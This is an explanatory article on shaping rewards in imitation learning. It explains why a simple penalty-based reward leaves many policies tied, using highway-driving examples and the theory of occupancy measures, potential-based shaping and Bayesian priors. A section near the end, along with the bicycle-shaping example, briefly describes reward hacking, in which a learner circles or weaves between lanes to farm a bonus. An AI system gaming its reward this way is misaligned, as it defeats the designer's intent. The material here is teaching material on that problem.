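# Shaping rewards as prior knowledge: why a reward function rarely singles out one target policy

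## What are shaping rewards, demonstrations and target policies?

Reinforcement learning and imitation learning are two ways of training a machine to make a sequence of decisions, such as steering a car through traffic. In reinforcement learning, the machine learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score called the reward. In imitation learning, it learns from recordings of an expert and tries to act as the expert would. A shaping reward is an especially simple reward, often just one or two rules, such as a penalty for every collision. It describes good behaviour in general but leaves the details open.

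Judah, Fern and colleagues (2014), in *Imitation Learning with Demonstrations and Shaping Rewards*, proposed that a teacher supply both a shaping reward and recordings of an expert. The teacher uses the reward to describe what many acceptable ways of acting have in common, and the recordings to show which one the machine should learn. They argued that a machine given only the reward would seldom find the expert's way of acting, because others would often score just as well.

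### A car on a highway

A simulated highway illustrates these terms. Abbeel and Ng built an early version for *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), and Judah and colleagues used a later one from Cohn, Durfee and Singh's *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (2011). The road has three lanes and a shoulder on each side, so a car can be in any of five positions across it. The learner's car travels at a constant speed and can only steer. Every other car stays in its lane at its own constant speed, which the simulator picks at random.

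At each time step the learner receives a *state*, a description of its situation. Cohn and colleagues encoded the state as 68 yes-or-no features. Five record which lane the car is in, and three record whether it is hitting, tailgating or trailing another car. The other sixty record, for the car's own lane and the lane on each side, whether a collision would occur at each of twenty future moments.

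The learner then takes an *action*: moving one lane to the left, moving one lane to the right or staying put. The action and the movement of the traffic produce a new state, and the cycle starts again. Such a loop is usually called a Markov decision process. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that the next state in such a process depends on the current state and the action, and can also depend on chance. A full run of these steps is an *episode*, and the number of steps in it is the *horizon*, written *H*. Judah and colleagues let each driving episode run for 200 steps.

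A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Suppose a car is close behind a slow van in the right lane and the middle lane is free. Under one policy the car might move left with probability 0.9 and stay with probability 0.1, while under another it might always stay. A policy has to cover states that nobody has recorded, so copying an expert's route is not enough. Abbeel and Ng pointed out that highway traffic is different each time, so a car that repeated the expert's exact movements would soon be making moves that didn't fit the traffic around it.

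The *target policy* is the policy the teacher wants the machine to learn. In imitation learning, it is the expert's policy. The learner has no direct access to it, only to *demonstrations*, each a sequence of *H* states paired with the actions the expert took in them. A full driving demonstration holds 200 such pairs.

### Reward and value

A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, or to each pair of a state and an action. Judah and colleagues used one for driving that had only two penalties, one for being in a shoulder lane and one for a collision.

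Reward measures how well things are going at one step, while *value* measures how well they can be expected to go over the long run. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that a state with a low immediate reward has a high value if it usually leads to states with high rewards. Suppose the penalty on the highway is 1 point for each step on the shoulder and 50 points for a collision. The car is closing on a slow van, and the only other lane within reach is the shoulder. If the car swerves and spends four steps there, it loses 4 points. If it stays in its lane, it loses nothing at the next step but 50 points shortly afterwards. Swerving therefore has the higher value, even though staying gives a higher reward at the next step.

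Policies have values too. The *shaping value* of a policy is the total shaping reward it can expect to collect in an episode. If *R*ₛ is the shaping reward, π the policy, and *s*ₜ and *a*ₜ the state and action at step *t*, then

V(π) = E[ *R*ₛ(*s*₁, *a*₁) + *R*ₛ(*s*₂, *a*₂) + … + *R*ₛ(*s*_H, *a*_H) ],

where E stands for the average over everything that chance decides: the starting state, the traffic and any randomness in the policy itself. A *maximising policy* is one whose shaping value no other policy exceeds. The definition allows for ties.

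### What each method requires of the teacher

*Imitation Learning with a Value-Based Prior* (Syed and Schapire, 2012; first presented in 2007) describes reinforcement learning and imitation learning as two approaches to one problem. In reinforcement learning, the best policy is whichever policy collects the most reward on average, while in imitation learning it is the expert's policy by definition. For reinforcement learning, the teacher therefore has to write a reward that leads to the right behaviour, and for imitation learning, the teacher has to supply enough demonstrations for the machine to work out what the expert would do in situations they don't cover.

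A reward function can be hard to write even for a task the designer does well. Abbeel and Ng listed some of the things a driver balances, including a safe following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. A full reward for driving would need a weight for each item to set exactly how much of one the driver should give up for another. Both men could drive competently, but neither believed he could specify those weights with confidence. They suggested that a driver might really be maximising "personal happiness", but nobody knows how to compute that from the positions of cars.

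They reported that, in practice, engineers adjust the reward by hand until the machine behaves as intended. Syed and Schapire went further, arguing that once someone has tuned a reward to produce a particular behaviour, it is misleading to keep treating that reward as necessarily correct. They were interested in automated telephone agents, where callers rarely show clearly whether they are satisfied, so the designer has to base the reward largely on intuition.

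Demonstrations avoid the problem of weights. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of the field, observes that the reward in imitation learning is often unavailable or unused, since the aim is to reproduce the expert's behaviour. The simplest method treats this as classification and fits a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Judah and colleagues cited a theoretical justification for this method. If a policy accurately predicts the expert's actions in the states the expert tends to reach, its long-run value will be close to the expert's under any reward function, so the teacher need not know what the expert is maximising.

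That accuracy is hard to get from a limited number of recordings. Highway traffic can be arranged in a vast number of ways, and a demonstration passes through at most 200 of them. A careful expert may also rarely come close to crashing, and the recordings would then contain few examples of how to recover from dangerous situations.

Abbeel and Ng used a different method, *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which the machine infers a reward that would explain the demonstrations and then looks for a policy that does well on that reward. In Judah and colleagues' method, the teacher writes the shaping reward beforehand and gives it to the machine along with the demonstrations.

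### Two uses of "shaping reward"

The term "shaping reward" was already in use in reinforcement learning when Judah and colleagues adopted it, and they changed what it was for.

In the older use of the term, a shaping reward is an addition to the true reward, which defines the task. True rewards are often slow to arrive. If a car earns points only for reaching its exit, a learner that starts out steering at random may go through many episodes without earning any, and so learn little. A designer can add small, frequent rewards for signs of progress, and the learner then trains on the sum of these and the true reward. The designer still judges the finished policy by the true reward.

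A careless addition to the reward can change the task. A car that earns a bonus each time it enters the right lane could collect more reward by weaving in and out of that lane than by driving to its exit. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified potential-based shaping, a form of addition that doesn't change which policies are best for the original task. Many researchers, including some who work on imitation, still mean this by "shaping reward". *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) uses the term for a transformed version of the expert's true reward that keeps the same policies optimal.

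Judah and colleagues set their problem in a Markov decision process without rewards, as Abbeel and Ng had done, so there was no true reward to add the shaping reward to. The learner receives the demonstrations, the shaping reward and a simulator for trying out policies. The shaping reward describes what the teacher believes about the expert, namely which states and actions are good or bad given the behaviour the teacher has in mind. Nothing guarantees that the expert's policy is among those that score highest on it, whereas providing that guarantee is the purpose of shaping in the 1999 sense.

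In their driving experiments, they trained each simulated driver by reinforcement learning on a fuller, more complicated reward, the *expert reward*. They later used it to grade the learners' behavior, but the learners never had access to it.

The two uses also differ in which source takes priority when there is a conflict. Judah had worked earlier with other colleagues on a system that combined a reward with a teacher's advice about actions, and that system aimed to maximise the reward even if that meant ignoring the advice. In the 2014 paper, the demonstrations define the goal, and the learner may disregard the shaping reward wherever it conflicts with them. The paper's algorithm, Shaped Imitation Learning (SHAIL), therefore searches for the policy with the highest shaping value among those that agree closely enough with the demonstrations.

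From here on, "shaping reward" has the 2014 meaning unless the text says otherwise.

### The claim

A learner with a shaping reward can't necessarily find the target policy by reinforcement learning alone. Judah and colleagues wrote that shaping rewards "seldom completely define the target policy", since other policies will often maximise the shaping value too. The reward captures properties that different target policies in the same domain are likely to share, such as avoiding collisions. Demonstrations distinguish one target policy from another, for instance by showing which lane the driver prefers.

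Suppose one highway driver keeps to the right lane and another keeps to the middle, and each changes lanes only to pass slower cars. Traffic always leaves them room, so neither ever touches another car or the shoulder, and neither loses any points. The shaping reward consists only of penalties, so no policy can score above zero, and both drivers' policies maximise it. A machine that learned from the reward alone might drive like either of them, or wander between lanes for no reason, and get the same score. A teacher who wanted it to keep to the right lane would have to demonstrate that behaviour.

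Judah and colleagues wrote one shaping reward for two driving experts. The first expert preferred the rightmost lane and followed other cars at a safe distance. The second preferred a different lane, tailgated small cars and kept back from large ones. A learner given only that reward would have had the same information whichever expert it was supposed to copy.

The words "seldom" and "often" make the claim a generalisation about the rewards people tend to write, which the paper supports by example. The claim does not rule out a reward that only the target policy maximises.

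Whether a rule belongs in the shaping reward depends on which experts the learner should imitate and the conditions they drive in. Judah and colleagues said that penalties for collisions and shoulder driving agree with most target behaviours, which is hard to dispute for ordinary drivers. But Abbeel and Ng taught five driving styles in their simulator, and the penalties fit some of them badly. One style was to hit as many cars as possible. Another was to stay in the right lane and leave the road to avoid cars in it. The human demonstrator of that style spent about 29 per cent of the time on the right-hand shoulder and had no collisions. Even the demonstrator of the "nice" style, who ranked the shoulder below every traffic lane, spent nearly 7 per cent of the time on it. The learner's car in that version of the simulator was faster than all the others and could not brake, so leaving the road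 was sometimes the only way to avoid a crash.

### Why a teacher would want both

The main reason to use shaping rewards and demonstrations together is to save the expert's time. A penalty for collisions takes a line or two to write, and it applies in every state the simulator can produce, including those that no expert has visited. If the reward already steers the learner away from crashes and the shoulder of the road, the learner has less to learn from the expert's recordings, and Judah and colleagues hoped that fewer would be enough.

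The reduction in demonstrations should be larger when a machine has to learn from several people. Judah and colleagues described this situation as an agent facing many imitation problems within one domain. For example, if the teacher writes the rules of safe driving once, each new driver has to demonstrate only what is particular to that driver, without showing again that cars should not collide.

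The strength of this argument depends on how hard demonstrations are to obtain. In Abbeel and Ng's simulator, a demonstration was two minutes of driving by one of the authors. In the 2014 driving experiments, both experts were programs that could produce as many recordings as needed. The argument applies more strongly to settings like the one that concerned Cohn and colleagues, where a human operator has limited attention and every question about what to do next uses some of it. However, learning from a shaping reward also has a requirement: the machine must be able to try policies and see how they score. Judah and colleagues assumed a simulator for this. They thought the assumption reasonable because many domains either are simulations, such as video games, or already have good ones, such as computer networks. A teacher without a simulator would have to build one or let the machine try policies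 on a real road, where it could crash.

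## Why do many policies maximise the same shaping reward?

Policies can tie on the shaping reward in other problems too, as the two highway drivers did. In an invented example small enough to count by hand, thousands of policies share the top score.

### Ten traffic situations

Suppose a driving episode lasts a single step. The car meets one of ten equally likely traffic situations, and the policy picks one of five positions on the highway (three lanes and two shoulders). All three lanes are free in six of the situations, and another car occupies one lane in the other four. The policy loses 1 point if it picks a shoulder or an occupied lane, and nothing else affects the score.

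A *deterministic* policy always takes the same action in the same state, so here it is a list of ten choices. Each choice has five possible positions, which gives 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 policies. To avoid every penalty, a policy must pick one of three free lanes in each of the six clear situations and one of two free lanes in each of the other four. So 3⁶ × 2⁴ = 11,664 policies, about 0.1 per cent of the total, get the highest possible score of zero.

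An expert who keeps to the right lane and moves to the middle when a car is in the way follows one of the 11,664 penalty-free policies. A policy drawn at random from that set would match the expert's in four of the ten situations on average, compared with two for a policy drawn from the full list. So the reward gives the learner some information about the expert's policy, but 64 of the penalty-free policies differ from it in all ten situations.

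Changing the size of the penalties doesn't reduce the number of policies that maximise the reward. If the penalty for a collision were 50 points instead of 1, the same 11,664 policies would score zero, and only the ranking of the other policies would change. Adding situations makes more policies score zero. With twenty situations in the same proportions, only about 0.00014 per cent of policies would score zero, but that is more than 136 million policies.

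In the example, each episode ends after one choice, so nothing the car does affects what it meets next. On the simulated highway, however, a lane change at one step changes the options at the following steps, so the number of penalty-free policies is not a simple product. The general argument therefore uses the time a policy spends in each state.

### From policies to visits

The argument is simplest for problems that have finitely many states and actions, run indefinitely and *discount* later rewards. A reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a penalty ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

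The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how often the policy visits each pair of a state and an action, with later visits discounted in the same way. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, define it as

d(*s*, *a*) = (1 − γ) × [ P₀(*s*, *a*) + γ P₁(*s*, *a*) + γ² P₂(*s*, *a*) + … ],

where Pₜ(*s*, *a*) is the probability that the car is in state *s* and takes action *a* at step *t*. The factor 1 − γ makes all the entries add up to one, so each entry is a share of the policy's discounted time. The ten-situation example has fifty pairs, and its one-step episodes correspond to γ = 0. A deterministic policy there has an occupancy of 0.1 for each of the ten pairs it uses and zero for the other forty.

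The shaping value follows directly from these shares:

V(π) = [ 1 / (1 − γ) ] × the sum over all pairs of *R*ₛ(*s*, *a*) × d(*s*, *a*).

*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) uses the same identity, without the scaling factor, to restate reinforcement learning as a choice among occupancy measures. Value is linear in occupancy, so if one policy's occupancy is halfway between those of two others, its value is halfway between theirs. Value is not linear in the action probabilities, because changing what the car does now also changes which states it reaches later.

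Not every table of shares is possible. No entry can be negative, and the car can't be in a state more often than it starts or arrives there. With μ(*s*) for the probability of starting in *s* and P(*s* | *s*′, *a*′) for the probability of moving to *s* after action *a*′ in state *s*′, the entries must satisfy

sum over *a* of d(*s*, *a*) = (1 − γ) μ(*s*) + γ × the sum over *s*′ and *a*′ of P(*s* | *s*′, *a*′) d(*s*′, *a*′)

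for every state *s*. All these conditions are linear. As *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, the tables that meet them form a *convex polytope*, a flat-sided solid, usually in a great many dimensions. To turn one of these tables back into a policy, divide each entry by the total for its state.

### Corners, edges and facets

The points of a polytope that maximise a linear function form a *face*, which may be a corner, an edge or a whole flat facet. They are like the part of a cut gemstone that touches a table first when the stone is lowered without turning. The rules of the environment determine the shape of the stone, and the reward determines which way up it is.

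Value is linear in the occupancy measure, so if two occupancy measures both reach the highest value, every point on the straight line between them does too. The face of maximisers is a single point only if exactly one occupancy measure reaches that value. In the ten-situation example, the face has 11,664 corners, one for each penalty-free deterministic policy, and the policies that choose at random among free lanes fill the space between them.

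Judah and colleagues used fixed-length episodes without indefinite discounting, but the geometry is much the same. Hidajat (2026) describes the fixed-length version in *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces*, where visits are counted separately for each step and a policy can depend on the step number. The possible occupancy measures again form a polytope, and the best ones form a face of it. Hidajat also shows that a reward can change by an arbitrarily large amount without changing the optimal face, and raising the collision penalty from 1 to 50 is a small example.

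One mathematical objection to the claim that ties are common is that problems of this type have a unique solution for almost all objectives, as Müller, Çayci and Montúfar (2024) note in *Fisher-Rao Gradient Flows of Linear Programs and State-Action Natural Policy Gradients*. If each state-action pair had a random reward, an exact tie would have probability zero.

But people don't write shaping rewards by drawing random numbers. A teacher who writes two penalties gives zero to everything else, which in the example means 26 of the fifty pairs. Treating so many pairs alike makes the reward easy to write, but it also makes many policies tie. Adding a tiny random amount to each pair would leave one best policy, but the chance of it being the expert's would be 1 in 11,664. A reward with a single best policy helps only if its writer used knowledge of the expert to break the ties.

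### What the reward leaves open

A tie arises wherever two actions have the same expected future reward. In another of Judah and colleagues' tasks, the learner balances a pole on a moving cart. The shaping reward gives +1 for each step on which the pole is balanced and −1 otherwise, regardless of where the cart is. One expert keeps the cart near the centre of its track, while another moves it to a chosen spot on one side and holds it there. If neither drops the pole, both earn the same total reward.

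A reward can still determine behaviour that it has no term for. The driving penalties don't include following distance, but if driving close behind another car led to more collisions, a maximising policy would keep further back. The reward leaves open only the choices that don't affect, now or later, the events that earn or lose points, such as which lane to use when every lane is equally safe.

The reward also does not constrain what a policy would do in states it never reaches. Suppose every episode starts in a traffic lane and the car can always avoid the shoulder. A policy that never drives onto the shoulder could then include the rule "once on the shoulder, stay there" without losing any reward. If a steering fault later put the car on the shoulder, the policy would leave it there, and the penalties would continue.

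Two policies that differ only in unreached states have identical occupancy measures. As Hidajat points out, such policies have equal value under every reward, so changing the penalties could not make one score higher than the other. Adding an eleventh situation with probability zero to the example would multiply the number of penalty-free policies by five, to 58,320, without adding any points to the polytope. The expert's recordings wouldn't help either, since the expert would never meet that situation.

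When training episodes start from a wider range of states, the reward covers more states. Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, studied how well a trained controller copes with starting states not used in training. In the simple linear systems they analysed, this depended on how much exploration the system produced from the starting states used in training. They suggested that choosing those starting states carefully could greatly improve controllers in practice.

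A reward also cannot single out the policy of an expert who randomises. Suppose a driver on a clear road takes the right lane 70 per cent of the time and the middle lane 30 per cent. The value of this mixture is a weighted average of the values of its two actions, so it can equal the maximum only if both of them do. If the mixture is optimal, "always right" and "always middle" are therefore optimal too, whatever numbers the teacher puts in the reward. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) proves more generally that the optimal policies are exactly the mixtures of the optimal deterministic ones. A bonus for randomness in the policy itself could avoid this problem, but such a bonus is no longer a score of states and actions.

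### How training settles a tie

If the reward doesn't determine which policy a learner ends up with, other parts of the training process will, including the starting policy. Müller and colleagues analysed an idealised training method that improves a policy continuously and without sampling error. When several policies are equally good solutions, the method ends at the one closest to the starting policy in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

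Their result gives exact answers for the ten situations. If the untrained policy picks all five positions with equal probability, the trained policy picks each lane with probability one third in the clear situations and each free lane with probability one half in the others. If the untrained policy picks the left lane twice as often as any other position, the trained policy takes the left lane half the time on a clear road and each of the other lanes a quarter of the time. Training removes the penalised positions and keeps the remaining ones in their original proportions. The learner does not drive like the expert in either case, since the expert always keeps right on a clear road.

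The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the policy, also affects which optimal policy training reaches, because different optimisers imply different measures of closeness. Müller and Cayci studied an idealised form of the natural policy gradient, a widely used family of methods, and found that it also favours the optimal policy nearest its starting point, but by a measure that compares action probabilities state by state. *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (2021) identifies a related tendency towards more random optimal policies in methods that train a policy alongside an estimate of its value. That analysis covers finitely many states and a simple class of policies, so it may not describe large neural networks.

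In ordinary training, chance plays a larger part. Judah and colleagues' optimiser starts several times from random weights and keeps the best policy it has found, replacing it only when a new one scores strictly higher. If two restarts tied for the top score on the shaping reward alone, the optimiser would keep whichever policy it found first.

Exploration affects the outcome because a learner can't settle on an action it knows nothing about. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave a learner a problem with one state and a range of actions from −5 to 5. The reward had two peaks of equal width, at −2 and 2. The learner had data only on actions between −3 and 0 and could not collect more. With a small bonus for randomness, it settled on the peak at −2 and missed the one at 2, which its data didn't cover. With a somewhat larger bonus,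 it relied on wildly wrong estimates for actions it had never seen and found neither peak.

### Evidence from repeated runs

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reports a clear experiment on exact ties, in which two players each chose one of ten levers without seeing the other's choice. Matching on any of nine levers earned 1 point, matching on the tenth earned 0.9, and a mismatch earned nothing. Players who trained together learned to earn the full point. Players from separate training runs failed to coordinate when paired, because different runs had settled on different levers.

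The program computed each improvement exactly, without sampling, so the starting policies must have determined the choice among the nine levers. The reward correctly gave a point for matching, as the researchers wanted, but it contained no information about which lever to use.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another hints. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports that training runs with similar final performance could learn very different conventions for what a hint meant. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) compares 30 runs on a tiny version of the game, each from a different random starting point. The runs could settle on either of two signalling conventions, and players with different conventions misread each other.

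These games all require players to agree on something arbitrary, which makes ties especially easy to find. The evidence from single learners covers more tasks but is less exact. Hussing and colleagues trained controllers for 18 simulated movement tasks, with ten runs of each method per task. Both standard methods they tested earned high rewards, but the action probabilities differed greatly between runs. In a running task, one policy began with a small hop, another walked at first, and a third made a medium-sized hop and then a larger jump. The total rewards were not exactly equal, so some of the variation may come from imperfect training rather than true ties.

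Their remedy, which fits the theory, was to increase the bonus for randomness wherever the learner's estimates were unreliable. This pulled every run towards the same uniform policy. The measured differences between runs fell about a hundredfold, with little or no loss of reward at well-chosen settings. A shared starting preference can therefore make runs produce similar policies, but nothing in the method makes those policies match a particular expert's.

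Separate runs don't always produce incompatible behaviour. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) tests five independently trained sets of simulated drivers, both on their own and mixed with drivers from other runs. Success rates and realism were nearly the same either way. This shows that the drivers could share a road, but not that they drove alike, since drivers with different lane preferences could pass the same test.

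When the training reward does not separate policies well enough, developers sometimes use a second criterion to choose among them after training. In a robot task from *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some policies learned to turn a peg by dropping it above the hole and grasping it again. This worked in simulation but needed timing too precise for the real robot. The developers trained several policies from different random seeds, added noise to the policies' actions and kept the policy that succeeded most often.

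### How this differs from reward hacking

*Reward hacking* occurs when a learner gets a high score by doing something the designer didn't want, as with the car that weaves in and out of the right lane to collect a bonus. That reward is faulty because it ranks a bad policy above the expert's. The reward in the ten-situation example doesn't have this fault. The teacher wants the learner to avoid collisions and shoulders, every maximising policy does so, and the expert's policy is one of them.

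If the reward is faulty, a better optimiser may find the bad policy more reliably. If the reward is correct but incomplete, a better optimiser gets the learner to a penalty-free policy sooner but does not help it identify which one the expert follows. The expert's recordings contradict a reward that favours weaving, whereas they agree with the collision penalty and also show the expert's lane preference. In principle, each recorded choice in the example rules out some of the tied policies.

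An incomplete reward can still be harmful, though. Suppose the teacher forgets the shoulder penalty and punishes only collisions. The policy then has five acceptable positions in each clear situation and four in each of the others, so 5⁶ × 4⁴ = 4,000,000 deterministic policies maximise the reward. The expert's policy is still among them, so no bad policy scores higher. But only 11,664 of them, about 0.3 per cent, stay off the shoulder in every situation. A learner that picked one at random would almost certainly drive on the shoulder in at least one situation.

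The reward can also conflict mildly with a good expert. If the expert sensibly used the shoulder in one of the ten situations, the expert's policy would score −0.1. All 11,664 penalty-free policies would rank above it, and another 116,639 policies with exactly one penalised choice would tie with it. Maximising the reward would then exclude the expert's policy, even though the expert made no penalised choice in the other nine situations.

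## In what sense is a reward prior knowledge?

Prior knowledge is the information a learner has before it sees any data. A reward can provide it by guiding the learner towards good policies, so that training takes less time, or by expressing a belief about which policy the expert follows. Potential-based shaping, the method from 1999, guides the learner. The shaping rewards of Judah and colleagues have to express a belief, because a potential-based reward on its own gives every policy the same score.

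### How a bonus for progress can go wrong

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a learner to balance a bicycle while riding it to a particular place. In their first experiments they rewarded the learner for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because the learner earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the way back.

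Toryn Klassen quoted this result in his 2016 slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* and reduced the problem to a row of four states with a goal at the right end. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, and every other move loses 1 point. To encourage progress, the designer adds a 3-point bonus for each move to the right. A move right followed by a move left then earns (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1 point, so a bicycle that goes back and forth forever earns more than one that reaches the goal.

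Ng, Harada and Russell's remedy was to give each state a score, its *potential* Φ(*s*), and to reward the learner for the discounted change in that score:

F(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where *s*′ is the next state and γ the discount factor. Klassen's row has no discounting, so γ = 1, and potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 still give a bonus of 3 for each move to the right. But a move to the left now costs an extra 3. Going back and forth loses 2 points, exactly as it would with no bonus at all.

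Their theorem covers any potential. If a designer adds F to the true reward, the policies that were optimal before are still optimal, and no others become so. The proof uses the optimal *Q-value* of an action, Q\*(*s*, *a*), which is the discounted reward a learner can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts as well as possible afterwards. Optimal Q-values satisfy Bellman's equation,

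Q\*(*s*, *a*) = E[ R + γ max Q\*(*s*′, *a*′) ],

where R is the true reward for the step and the maximum is over the next action *a*′. Subtracting Φ(*s*) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(*s*′) inside the average, gives

Q\*(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*) = E[ R + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) + γ max ( Q\*(*s*′, *a*′) − Φ(*s*′) ) ].

This is Bellman's equation for a problem whose reward is R + F. With discounting, the equation has only one solution, so the optimal Q-values of the shaped problem are Q\*(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*). Shaping subtracts the same amount from the Q-value of every action in a state, so the actions that were best, including any that tied, are still best.

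The same subtraction applies to the value of any policy, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that any change other than adding this form of reward or rescaling the original reward can lead to a worse policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

The theorem lets the designer choose a potential that makes learning easy. The ideal choice is the optimal value of each state. The best action in every state then has a shaped Q-value of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so the learner can compare actions by their expected reward at the next step, without looking further ahead. The designer doesn't know the optimal values in advance but may have a rough estimate. In a grid where a move goes in the intended direction about 80 per cent of the time, Ng, Harada and Russell used minus the distance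 to the goal, divided by 0.8, as the potential.

### Shaping as a first guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a designer can get the same effect without adding any reward. His proof concerns Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with an estimated Q-value for each state and action. After each step the learner computes an error,

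*r* + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*),

where *r* is the reward it has just received, and moves the entry Q(*s*, *a*) by a fixed fraction of that error.

Wiewiora compared two such learners. One starts with an ordinary table and receives the shaping reward F in addition to *r*. The other receives only *r* but starts with Φ(*s*) added to every entry for state *s*. Suppose they have the same experiences and have so far made the same changes to their tables. At the next step, the shaped learner's error includes γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) because F is part of its reward. The other learner's error includes the same amount because its estimates for the next state contribute γΦ(*s*′) and the entry it is correcting contributes −Φ(*s*). The two errors are equal, so both learners make the same change, and by induction they make the same changes at every later step.

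For example, suppose γ is 0.9, a step leads from a state with potential 2 to one with potential 4, and each learner corrects half of its error. The true reward for the step is zero. The shaped learner's table starts at zero, so the shaping reward of 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6 raises its entry from 0 to 0.8. The other learner's table starts at the potentials, so its error is 0 + 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6 and its entry rises from 2 to 2.8. The two entries still differ by 2, the potential of the first state.

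That gap is the same for every action in a state, so it does not affect a learner that chooses by comparing Q-values. Wiewiora noted that almost all the policies people use in reinforcement learning work this way, including the usual methods of exploration. Given the same experience, the two learners choose their next action with the same probabilities.

The knowledge in a potential is therefore a first guess about how good each state is, which experience gradually overwrites. If the initial Q-values are too low, a learner may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach the goal even once. In deterministic environments, initial values that are too high keep this time polynomial. Wiewiora concluded that designers should choose potentials carefully, even though the choice doesn't change which policies are optimal.

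### Why guidance can't identify an expert

Judah and colleagues had no true reward to add a shaping reward to. If their shaping reward had been potential-based, a policy's value would have consisted of F alone. Over *T* steps from a starting state *s*₀, the discounted total is

[ γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀) ] + [ γ²Φ(*s*₂) − γΦ(*s*₁) ] + … + [ γᵀΦ(*s*_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(*s*_T₋₁) ].

Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket, which leaves γᵀΦ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀). If the potential is bounded and γ is less than one, the first term shrinks to zero as the episode goes on, so the total approaches −Φ(*s*₀).

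That total doesn't depend on the policy. A driver who keeps to the right lane and a driver who hits every car both get −Φ(*s*₀). In the ten-situation example, where γ = 0, F is −Φ(*s*), which depends on the traffic situation but not on the position the car picks. So all 9,765,625 deterministic policies tie, compared with 11,664 under the penalties for collisions and shoulders.

The 2014 episodes had a fixed length and no discounting, which changes the result slightly. With γ = 1, the shaping rewards add up to the potential of the last state minus that of the first, so a potential could favour policies that finish in particular states. It still couldn't replace a collision penalty, because two episodes that start and finish in the same states would get the same total even if one of them contained ten collisions.

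A potential might also affect which of several tied policies a learner ends up with, because it changes the learner's starting estimates. But the teacher would have no reason to expect that policy to be the expert's.

### A belief about the expert

Syed and Schapire used a reward to describe how the expert probably behaves. They assumed that the expert is "roughly reward-seeking" under a simple reward that the teacher writes down, but that the expert's policy may be quite different from the best one. The learner tries to estimate the expert's policy rather than maximise the reward.

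The intended application was automated telephone agents. Callers and operators both want to finish the conversation quickly, so a designer can give higher rewards to states nearer the end of a call without specifying how people get there. Recordings of real calls would supply the rest. Data was a concern because a developer can't test a new way of handling calls on old recordings, and testing on real callers is expensive. Researchers had therefore begun to build simulated callers from data, and they hoped prior knowledge would reduce how much data they needed.

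Syed and Schapire expressed the assumption as a probability for each policy before the learner sees any demonstrations:

P(π) ∝ exp( αV(π) ),

where V(π) is the policy's value under the teacher's reward and α is a number, zero or more, that sets the strength of the belief. At α = 0 all policies are equally likely. As α grows, the probability concentrates on policies with high values. Doubling every penalty has the same effect as doubling α, so the size of the penalties now matters. Larger penalties make the policies that incur them less likely.

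After seeing demonstrations D, the learner can compare two policies by Bayes' rule. The probability of each is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that it would have produced the recorded actions. Dividing one by the other gives the posterior odds:

P(π₁ | D) / P(π₂ | D) = [ P(D | π₁) / P(D | π₂) ] × exp( α[ V(π₁) − V(π₂) ] ).

The first factor is the *likelihood ratio*. It depends only on the probability each policy assigns to the expert's recorded actions, because the traffic's randomness is the same under both policies and cancels out.

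If the two policies have equal value, the second factor is exp(0) = 1 for any α, so the reward doesn't affect the odds and only demonstrations can separate the policies. Suppose two drivers never lose a point, but in one clear situation the first takes the right lane 90 per cent of the time and the middle lane otherwise, while the second does the reverse. One recording of the expert taking the right lane in that situation makes the first driver's policy nine times as likely as the second's, and three recordings make it 729 times as likely.

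When the values differ, the reward and the demonstrations can favour different policies, and repeated demonstrations can outweigh the reward. For example, suppose two policies differ only in one of the ten situations, where one picks a free lane with probability 0.9 and the shoulder with probability 0.1, and the other does the reverse. The situation comes up in a tenth of episodes, so the values differ by 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. With α = 50, the prior odds are exp(4), or about 55 to 1, in favour of the policy that prefers the free lane. Each recording of the expert choosing the shoulder in that situation divides these odds by nine, so they fall to about 6 to 1 after one recording and become about 1.5 to 1 in favour of the other policy after two.

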